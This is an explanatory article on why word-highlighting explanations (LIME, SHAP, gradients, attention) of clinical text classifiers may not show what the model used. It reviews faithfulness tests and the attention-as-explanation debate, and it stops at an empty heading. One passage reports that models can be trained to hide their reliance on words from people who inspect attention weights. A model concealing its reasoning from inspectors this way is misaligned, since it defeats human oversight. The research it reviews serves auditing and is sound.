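# Limits of highlighted-text explanations for text classifiers in high-stakes decisions

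## What a highlighted span claims and how it is computed

A text classifier is a model that reads a text and outputs a label or a probability, such as a 0.9 probability of diabetes. Hospitals and researchers use them to sort clinical notes by diagnosis, assign billing codes and estimate a patient's risk. The most accurate classifiers are usually neural networks, which compute their output from millions of learned numbers in a way nobody can follow by looking at those numbers. Software that shows predictions to clinicians therefore often highlights the words in the note that supposedly led to the output. A separate procedure usually picks those words after the model has produced its output.

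Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They took 467 discharge summaries (the documents a hospital writes when a patient leaves) from adults with kidney stones and trained a language model to predict from the text alone whether each patient had stayed longer than the group's median. They used LIME, a common highlighting method, to score the words in 20 summaries for their influence on the prediction. "No" was among the words that most often scored high. After the researchers filtered out function words and symbols, "pain" was among the most frequent high-scoring words that remained.

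A clinician who sees "pain" highlighted beside the prediction "long stay" could draw three conclusions: that the model used this word, that the word is good evidence for a long stay, and that the prediction is right. Even in principle, a highlighting method could establish only that the model used the word, because the method uses only the model and the note, not medical knowledge or what later happened to the patient.

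*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. So the model was usually right and apparently did use the highlighted words, but those words were no evidence about religion. The highlight was useful because any reader could see that the words were irrelevant, whereas a highlight on "pain" in a discharge summary would give no such warning.

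Ribeiro and colleagues also had medicine in mind. Their opening illustration shows a model that predicts flu, with "sneeze" and "headache" marked as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor uses these marks to decide whether to trust the prediction. The illustration shows "no fatigue" as a single item, but a method that scores single words has to split it into "no" and "fatigue", which matters a good deal.

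### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg considered it dangerous that many papers had conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and acts on a convincing explanation that misrepresents how the model reached it.

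A doctor's approval of a highlight is therefore evidence only of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They argue that usefulness does not establish faithfulness either, and give the example of an invented highlighter that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would signal an error, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

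They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so for any method somebody will find an input on which the explanation doesn't match what the model does. They think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

Most highlights on clinical notes are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a procedure outside the model's own computation produces them after training. These procedures are attribution methods, which take a trained model and compute a score for each word of one input (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*). The highlight displays those scores. According to *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*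 (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a highlight can consist of single words, snippets of several words or whole sentences, and it can mark everything relevant or only enough to support the label. A reader who does not know which of these the software is designed to mark cannot tell whether an unhighlighted word is irrelevant or just not needed to support the label.

The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose calculation a person can read and check, such as a short sum of named factors (two points for a fever, one point for age over 65). Such a model needs no separate procedure to estimate how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and they would hold these models to the same tests as everything else. Writing about biomedicine in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*,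 Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) go further and replace the two-way division with a continuum that depends on how much of the model a user can keep in mind. Their point is fair for a linear model with ten thousand weights but weaker for a sum of six factors.

### How the scores are computed

The methods are easier to compare on an invented two-word note, "denies pain", for which the classifier estimates the probability that the patient is in pain. Suppose the model outputs 0.10 when neither word is present, 0.90 for "pain" alone, 0.10 for "denies" alone and 0.20 for both. Its output correctly reflects that "denies" cancels most of the effect of "pain".

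Leave-one-out is the simplest attribution method. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on the text $x$. The score of token $i$ (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text) is the fall in the output when the software deletes that token and runs the model again:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \setminus i)$$

The score for "pain" is 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10, and the score for "denies" is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. Both are correct, but some displays colour only the positive scores, as Ribeiro and colleagues do for images. Such a display highlights "pain" even though the patient has none, and leaves "denies" unmarked even though it affected the output most.

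Gradient methods replace deletion with a very small change. A neural network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ records how fast the output would change if each number in the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$ moved slightly. That gives hundreds of values per token, which the software must boil down to one. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list the usual options: the average of the values, the sum of their absolute sizes, or the length of the gradient as a vector. The last two are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that raised the output from one that lowered it. Gradient times input keeps the sign, because it multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the embedding and adds up the products:

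$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

For a linear model, the gradient times the input is each feature's weight times its value, which is the natural way to divide a sum among its terms. For a neural network, this method can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though the change in $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. A classifier's output is often flat in the same way when the classifier is highly confident.

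Their remedy is integrated gradients. It requires a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and it averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat-stretch example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is one half and the distance travelled is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough for most networks. They advise users to check that the scores add up.

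For text, the baseline replaces every embedding with zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this corresponds to no valid text, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that satisfies certain reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They offer four corrected sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods.

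The four outputs for "denies pain" are not enough to compute either kind of gradient score, because both depend on what the model does between texts, at embeddings that correspond to no word. For example, suppose that $p$ and $d$ run from 0 to 1 as "pain" and "denies" go from absent to fully present, and that the output is $0.10 + 0.80p - 0.70pd$. This reproduces all four outputs. Gradient times input then gives +0.10 for "pain" and −0.70 for "denies", the same as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gives +0.45 and −0.35. Another model could have the same outputs on every real text but different outputs in between, and so receive different scores.

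LIME (the letters stand for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients and treats the model as a sealed box. It makes many copies of the note with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. The weights of $g$ are the scores. In full, it looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

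where $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words it still contains, and $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ gives more weight to copies at a small distance $D$ from the original. The penalty $\Omega$ limits the explanation to $K$ words, a number the user sets.

With two words there are four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best linear fit gives "pain" +0.45 and "denies" −0.35, and it misses the model's output by 0.175 on each copy. For "denies" alone it predicts a probability below zero. If the weighting is so tight that the empty copy hardly counts, the scores become +0.10 for "pain" and −0.70 for "denies". Whether "pain" gets a large or small score therefore depends on the width $\sigma$, a setting few readers of a highlight will hear of. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where the model is strongly non-linear even near the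 note, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest that the software estimate the quality of the fit and show it to the user.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Picture the words arriving one at a time, and record how much the output changes when each arrives. The change depends on which words are already there, so the rule averages over every possible order of arrival. The result is the Shapley value:

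$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of words, $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out word $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. In the two-word note, "pain" adds 0.80 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.90) and 0.10 if it comes second (from 0.10 to 0.20), for an average of +0.45. "Denies" adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 0.70 if it comes second, for an average of −0.35. The two scores sum to +0.10, the difference between the outputs for the full note and an empty one. The score for "pain" is more than twice the probability of 0.20 that the model assigned to the patient being in pain.

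Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of tokens. A note of 300 tokens has about $10^{90}$ subsets, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights in LIME's regression produces the Shapley values, and that only these values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

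Their theorem assumes a rule for what it means for a word to be absent, and the choice of rule changes the scores. SHAP's official definition averages the output over all inputs that share the words still present, rather than deleting the missing words. The value for "pain" alone would then be an average over notes that contain the word, including the many that say "no pain", and could be well below 0.90. Since nobody can compute that average for real text, Lundberg and Lee allow simplifications, such as filling the gaps as though words occurred independently. Implementations for text often fill the gaps with a neutral placeholder instead.

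Attention weights have a different origin, because the model computes them itself. Many language models at some stage merge the representations $h_i$ of the tokens into a weighted average:

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is a relevance value that the network has learned to compute for token $i$. The weights $a_i$ are positive and sum to 1, and they come at no extra cost, so it is tempting to colour the tokens with the largest ones. Like the length of a gradient, they carry no sign. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in networks with a memory a token also influences the output by routes that bypass attention. And by the time the network takes the average, earlier layers have usually mixed the tokens, so that the representation at the position of "pain" may already contain the information that "denies" came before it. A large weight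 on that position does not mean that the model relied on the word "pain".

All of these methods return one number per token. This format assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report from the literature but do not endorse. The two-word note violates the independence assumption. The model has learned that "pain" counts unless "denies" precedes it, and one number per word cannot express that rule. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

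### Testing a highlight by deletion

If a highlight shows what the model used, then removing the highlighted words should change the output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two standard measures, as part of a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted tokens. Then

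$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output fell when the highlighted words were removed. Sufficiency is easy to misread because a low value is good. It means the highlighted words alone were enough to keep the output where it was.

On "denies pain", the predicted class is "not in pain", with probability 0.80. A highlight on "denies" has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, both very good. A highlight on "pain" has a comprehensiveness of −0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.70, both very bad. The tests can therefore be used to identify the misleading display. However, they are closely related to the highlighting methods they evaluate, since comprehensiveness for a single token is its leave-one-out score for the predicted class.

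Attribution methods produce scores, but the tests require a definite set of words. DeYoung and colleagues either take the top-scoring tokens, up to the average number that people marked in that dataset, or average the test results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They compare all results with those from random scores, which is necessary because removing enough words of any kind will change the output of most models.

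One of their datasets consists of full articles about clinical trials, and the task is to decide whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome. Attention weights agreed well with the passages that people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.506 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random scores got 0.014. Yet removing the tokens with the most attention had no more effect than removing random ones (a comprehensiveness of −0.002 against −0.001), so the highlights were plausible but, by this test, not faithful. However, the model was poor, with an F1 of 0.429 (F1 combines the share of correct alarms with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect), and DeYoung and colleagues observe that the measures differ little between methods when the model is weak.

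On film reviews, where the model reached an F1 of 0.970, all the methods did better than chance. LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, the gradient 0.142 and attention 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores. These results are not conclusive, because a text with words removed is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may fall for that reason rather than because the removed words mattered.

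One design avoids the need for such tests. Some models in ERASER have two parts. The first selects a few snippets, and the second predicts the label from those snippets alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat these highlights as faithful by construction, provided that the two parts are independent, because the second part never sees the rest of the text. This guarantees which text the model used, but not how the model used it. For example, a two-part model that selects "denies pain" could still have treated that phrase as a report of pain.

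### The same word twice

A clinical note may state the same diagnosis in the patient's history, the assessment and the discharge list. Suppose that a note mentions "diabetes" twice, and that the classifier outputs 0.90 if either or both mentions are present and 0.10 if neither is.

Leave-one-out gives each mention a score of 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, so the word responsible for the entire prediction is not highlighted anywhere in the note. The Shapley calculation gives 0.80 to whichever mention is added first and nothing to the other, so each averages 0.40. LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it treats a text as a bag of words, so it removes both mentions together and gives the word a single score of 0.80. Versions of LIME that mask tokens by position, such as the one Bastings and colleagues use, treat the two mentions as separate items.

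The table gives the scores for both invented notes. The gradient rows assume that the output varies smoothly as words fade in, following the formula above for "denies pain" and $0.10 + 0.80(a + b - ab)$ for the two mentions $a$ and $b$.

| Method | "pain" | "denies" | Each "diabetes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.10 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | +0.10 | −0.70 | 0 |
| LIME by position, close copies only | +0.10 | −0.70 | 0 |
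| LIME by position, all copies equal | +0.45 | −0.35 | +0.40 |
| Shapley value | +0.45 | −0.35 | +0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.45 | −0.35 | +0.40 |

The methods in the upper three rows measure how the output would change if the note changed slightly. Those in the lower three assign credit using a range of partial notes, down to an empty one. Real models are less tidy than these formulas, so the rows would not match so neatly, but the two groups of methods would still measure different things. A score of zero for each mention of "diabetes" correctly shows that no single mention tipped the prediction, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the prediction depends on diabetes.

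The deletion tests do not show which score to prefer. Highlighting both mentions gives a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a perfect sufficiency of 0. Highlighting only one gives the same sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of 0, so it passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test.

Better mathematics does not help much either. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley rule on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two numbers, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number and so sets the result. The Shapley rule gives each variable half, because the result stays at zero unless both increase. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. Two programs can therefore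 colour different words in the same note without either being wrong. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which one word gets the highest score from one method and the lowest from two others. A clinician who finds "diabetes" uncoloured cannot tell whether the model ignored the word or the word supplied more evidence than the model needed, unless the software also shows which method produced the colours and what that method measures.

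## Attention weights as explanations of diagnoses read from discharge summaries

Attention weights have the most obvious claim to faithfulness of any score a highlight can display, because the model computes them while producing its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, observed that researchers often presented the weights as showing how a model works, including in work on billing codes that Sarah Wiegreffe co-wrote. They tested this claim and concluded that it mostly fails. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the tests did not support so strong a conclusion.

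Both sides used the same two clinical tasks, drawn from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. In the first, the model had to tell whether a discharge summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes. These summaries averaged 1,858 tokens, and 319 of the 1,614 in the test set had the code. In the second, every patient had anaemia, and the model had to tell whether it was chronic or acute. Jain and Wallace's network performed well enough to make its explanations worth examining, with an F1 of 0.79 on diabetes and 0.92 on anaemia.

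### Weights on hidden states

The network was a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, and after each word it updates a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forward through the note and another backward, then joins their summaries at each position to form the hidden state.

The hidden state at the word "diabetes" in the middle of a note combines the outputs of two LSTMs, one that has processed everything before the word and one that has processed everything after it. It can therefore hold information from anywhere in the note, and so can the hidden state at "the". The attention weights are assigned to these hidden states, so the problem with "denies pain", where one position can carry information about another word, extends to the whole note.

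For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained a much simpler model with attention, which they call the averaging encoder. Each hidden state in this model depends on a single word, so a weight on a hidden state is a weight on that word.

### Comparing the weights with other scores

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is the share of all token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

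For the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.38 on notes classified as diabetic and 0.47 on the rest. On the anaemia notes, it was 0.42 for one class and 0.43 for the other. For the averaging encoder, it was 0.68 on diabetes and 0.81 on anaemia. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.38 means that the two rankings order 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance, and a τ of 0.81 means they agree on about 90%.

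Part of that gap comes from the method. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so in the averaging encoder the gradient for a word includes that word's attention weight as a factor. This made the gradient and attention rankings almost certain to resemble each other. Leave-one-out scores do not have this problem, but they also agreed better with attention in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average across the datasets.

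Another difficulty is that τ is calculated over all 2,000 or so tokens in a note, most of them irrelevant, while a clinician sees only the few highlighted most brightly. Jain and Wallace accept that irrelevant words add noise, but reply that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. On nearly every dataset, those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. This is a good reply to the concern about noise but, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, it doesn't settle whether attention picks out the right top five words.

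### Changing the weights

Their other experiments changed only the attention weights of a trained model. They argued that if a highlight shows why the model reached its output, a very different highlight should go with a different output.

They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many cases it was tiny, even where the original weights had concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the most different set of weights $a'$ that would leave the output almost where it was. In its simplest form, the search is

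$$\max_{a'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(a') - f(a)| \le 0.01$$

where $a$ stands for the original weights and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of weights are. It runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69. The search often got close to the maximum. In one hostile film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the new ones favoured "was", with the same output of 0.01. Jain and Wallace point out that the two words cannot both be responsible for it.

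A line of algebra in Tutek and Šnajder (2020), *Staying True to Your Word*, makes this less mysterious. The last step of the network multiplies the attention-weighted average of the hidden states by a list of learned numbers $w$ and adds a constant $b$. Because the weights sum to 1, the result is also a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would produce one at a time:

$$w \cdot \sum_i a_i h_i + b = \sum_i a_i \,(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

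Attention weights strongly affect the diagnosis when only a few of the BiLSTM's hidden states contain the evidence for it. If the BiLSTM has spread the evidence so widely that each hidden state alone would give nearly the same diagnosis, changing the weights makes little difference.

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights clearly mattered for notes the model classified as diabetic, which they call an exception to the rule. Shuffling the weights for these notes changed the output substantially, and a search could not find very different weights that preserved it. For notes classified as not diabetic, the search easily found such weights. They suspect that a few words almost settle a diabetes diagnosis, so the output drops when attention moves off those words.

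Later results suggest that the exception is broader than that, at least for clinical text. Tutek and Šnajder trained the same kind of network and replaced its attention weights with equal or shuffled ones. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0 every time, meaning that the altered model correctly identified no diabetic patients. On anaemia, shuffling lowered an F1 of 92.4 (out of 100) by 22.4 points, or by 14.4 points with a different formula for attention. On news articles, it lowered F1 by only about 4 points. These numbers fit the algebra. When Tutek and Šnajder put all the attention on one position at a time, the average probability of the correct class was 0.887 for news, so most positions were enough on their own to identify the class, but only 0.568 for anaemia. The claim that one can rearrange attention without consequence therefore fits news articles much better than discharge summaries.

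These results show that the trained model depends on attention to particular positions, but not that the highlights on those summaries are faithful, because the hidden state at a position may contain information from words elsewhere. The reassuring result for diabetes also covers only positive predictions, and about four in five of the test notes did not carry the diabetes code. A note about a patient without diabetes may contain no word that marks the absence, in which case almost any weights give the same prediction and the highlighted words explain very little.

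Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention, which set aside the original words and checked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the decision. Their data were product, film and business reviews and questions from Yahoo Answers, with no clinical text. They removed hidden states in order of attention, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. They then repeated the process, ordering the states by the gradient with respect to each weight.

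Removing hidden states in order of attention weight changed decisions sooner than removing them in random order. But for every model in which hidden states mixed information between words, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Often the decision did not change until most of the hidden states had been removed. When Serrano and Smith trained models without any mixing, far fewer removals were enough, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This result, like the one for the averaging encoder, suggests that the recurrent layers are the main reason attention does poorly at identifying the words behind a decision.

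### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the changed weights. A trained network computes its weights with a component that learned alongside all the others, whereas Jain and Wallace removed that component and chose new weights for each text separately, so no trained model had produced them. With hundreds or thousands of positions averaged to produce one output number, it is unsurprising that some other combination of weights gives the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, because attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one.

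In one of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network with its attention weights frozen at equal values. On the two news datasets it lost less than 0.01 of F1, so they dropped those datasets, on the grounds that attention cannot explain a model that doesn't need it. Attention did help on the clinical tasks, where freezing the weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia. These drops are much smaller than Tutek and Šnajder's fall to an F1 of 0 because a network trained without useful attention weights can learn to find diabetes in other ways, while theirs had learned to rely on the weights before they were removed.

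Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points. On notes without diabetes, the weights varied widely between copies. This made them less impressed by the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for such notes, since ordinary retraining also produces large differences. Their criticism of the experiment is fair, but it offers little reassurance to a clinician, who would see the highlight on a negative prediction change whenever the hospital retrained the software, perhaps with no change in the prediction.

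To answer their main objection, they then trained a complete rival network to reproduce the original network's outputs while keeping its attention weights as far as possible from the original ones. A setting controlled how much that distance counted in training. A rival for diabetes matched the original F1 of 0.775 with an average divergence of 0.409, and one for anaemia reached an F1 of 0.942 with a divergence of 0.481. Trained models can therefore have the same accuracy and quite different highlights, though the differences are smaller than the search on individual notes had suggested. For diabetic notes, even small shifts in attention made the rival's outputs match the original's less closely, which again fits the idea that a few words decide the diagnosis.

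Tutek and Šnajder also ran this experiment and found it hard to interpret. A rival model that has to copy the original's outputs also has to copy its mistakes, which may push it towards the same words. The distances that Wiegreffe and Pinter measured could therefore understate how much the weights of an equally good model might differ.

The strongest evidence in favour of attention came from Wiegreffe and Pinter. They built a simple model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and fixed its attention weights to values obtained elsewhere, including those of the BiLSTM. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help this model. The table gives the model's F1 with each set of weights.

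| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The BiLSTM's weights were better than those the simple model learned itself, so they pick out words that are useful for the diagnosis. This does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated with their invented highlighter.

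On diabetes, the rival's weights guided the simple model badly, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such weights are not equally good alternatives. But this rival was extreme, with a divergence of 0.646, and its own F1 had already dropped to 0.690. They do not report the same test for the milder rival that had kept its accuracy. On anaemia, the tested rival still had an F1 of 0.938, and its weights guided the simple model as well as the original ones did, though they were far from them (a divergence of 0.576). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of chronic cases and to the handful of telling words in such notes, and add that this rival was closer to the original than the others were. Even so, on one of the two clinical tasks, their experiment produced a second highlight, from an equally accurate model, that could serve equally well as the explanation, as Jain and Wallace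 had said was possible.

The two sides ended up fairly close. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one, and that their results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Someone checking a diagnosis needs a faithful account, so their paper gives little support for using attention, as it stands, for that purpose.

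Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) report more encouraging results in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They estimated how much information hidden states carry about the model's output and compared this with the states' attention ranks, using datasets that included both clinical tasks. With a BiLSTM and the form of attention that Jain and Wallace had mainly used, higher-ranked states consistently tended to carry more information, though the ranking became unreliable where the weights were nearly equal. Because their method pools the hidden states of many texts at each rank, it describes a tendency and cannot show whether the highlight on one patient's note is reliable. It also does not test the step from hidden states to words, which is the source of most of the doubt.

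Tutek and Šnajder tried to repair that step by adding a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. On anaemia, F1 fell only from 92.4 to 91.3, and the model became more sensitive to changes in its attention weights, as they had hoped. They consider the attention weights of such a model more faithful but "by no means" foolproof, and warn that one bad explanation can have consequences when people act on it.

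### Why use attention at all

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked the question of why anyone would use attention instead of other attribution methods. Researchers on both sides mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and those other methods exist for that purpose. They follow the whole path from the words to the output, whereas attention describes only one point along it. Jain and Wallace had even used two of them, gradients and leave-one-out, as the standard for judging attention.

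Convenience is a weak reason to use attention weights instead of gradients as explanations, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still demonstrably relying on them. Whoever trains a model can therefore hide its reliance on certain words from people who inspect its attention weights.

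Bastings and Filippova address developers who want to understand or improve a model. They allow that attention could serve other people and purposes, and mention a study in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. A clinician who reads a highlight to decide whether to trust a diagnosis has the same need for faithfulness as a developer. Bastings and Filippova don't claim that the alternatives are good enough, and they share the doubts about deletion and about giving each word a single score.

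### Transformer classifiers

Most medical text classifiers are now transformers such as BERT, according to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026). A transformer has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, called heads, so somebody has to decide which weights to display. The mixing problem also gets worse, because each layer mixes what earlier layers have already mixed. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes attention as increasingly diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular words.

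A common remedy is attention rollout, which follows the mixing through all $L$ layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

Each row of the table $A^{(\ell)}$ lists how much one position draws on every other position in layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each representation that passes through unchanged. Multiplying the tables estimates how much of each original word reaches each final position. The formula leaves out the layers' other calculations and has no term for the output, so it would highlight the same words for "diabetes" as for "no diabetes".

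Attention on its own also does worse in direct comparisons. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) tested transformer text classifiers and found methods based purely on attention notably weaker than SHAP and gradient methods. A method that combined attention with gradients and Shapley values did about as well as SHAP. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) used time series of hospital records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, instead of text. It found attention weighted by gradients about as faithful as integrated gradients and about 15 times faster. Serrano and Smith (2019) similarly found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient often gave a slightly better ranking than the gradient alone. Attention is usable in these studies because the methods add information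 about how the output responds to changes.

Medical readers have also found plain attention unhelpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by study design, with help from a transformer whose F1 score was 0.97. The interface coloured the words of each abstract by their attention in the final layer, averaged over the heads. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts mostly rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words between 1.5 and 2.6, while they rated the model's predicted probability above 4. Ratings also varied with the display. For systematic reviews, shaded backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75, though both showed the same kind of weights. The study had only five participants and did not measure faithfulness, but it is evidence against defending attention on the grounds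 that readers find it helpful.

Attention has done much better at tracing the sentences of machine-written clinical summaries back to their sources. With one general-purpose language model, *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) used attention to reach an F1 of 92 (out of 100) on radiology reports and 88 on records of conversations. Asking the model to cite its own sources mostly scored in the low 30s. Attention can be scored on this task because a summary restates particular passages, so each sentence has a correct source. There is no comparable correct answer for a diagnosis drawn from a whole note, so *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* compares explanation methods only with one another, which can show that two methods disagree but not which of them is wrong.

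## Tests that plant a known shortcut in the training data

Faithfulness is hard to test mainly because nobody knows which words a trained model used, so there is no correct answer to compare a highlight with. Without one, a bad test result is ambiguous. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes this problem for attribution scores of features inside a language model. A result near zero could mean that the scores are unfaithful or that the test cannot detect faithfulness. The researchers therefore check their test on edits with a known effect. They delete the only positive or negative word from a film-review sentence and see whether the test detects the change.

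Bastings and colleagues add a shortcut to the training data (a feature that predicts the label but is not a sound reason for it), confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether each attribution method gives the shortcut the highest scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this test provides a known answer about what the model relied on, which human markings of the evidence cannot provide.

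### How the protocol works

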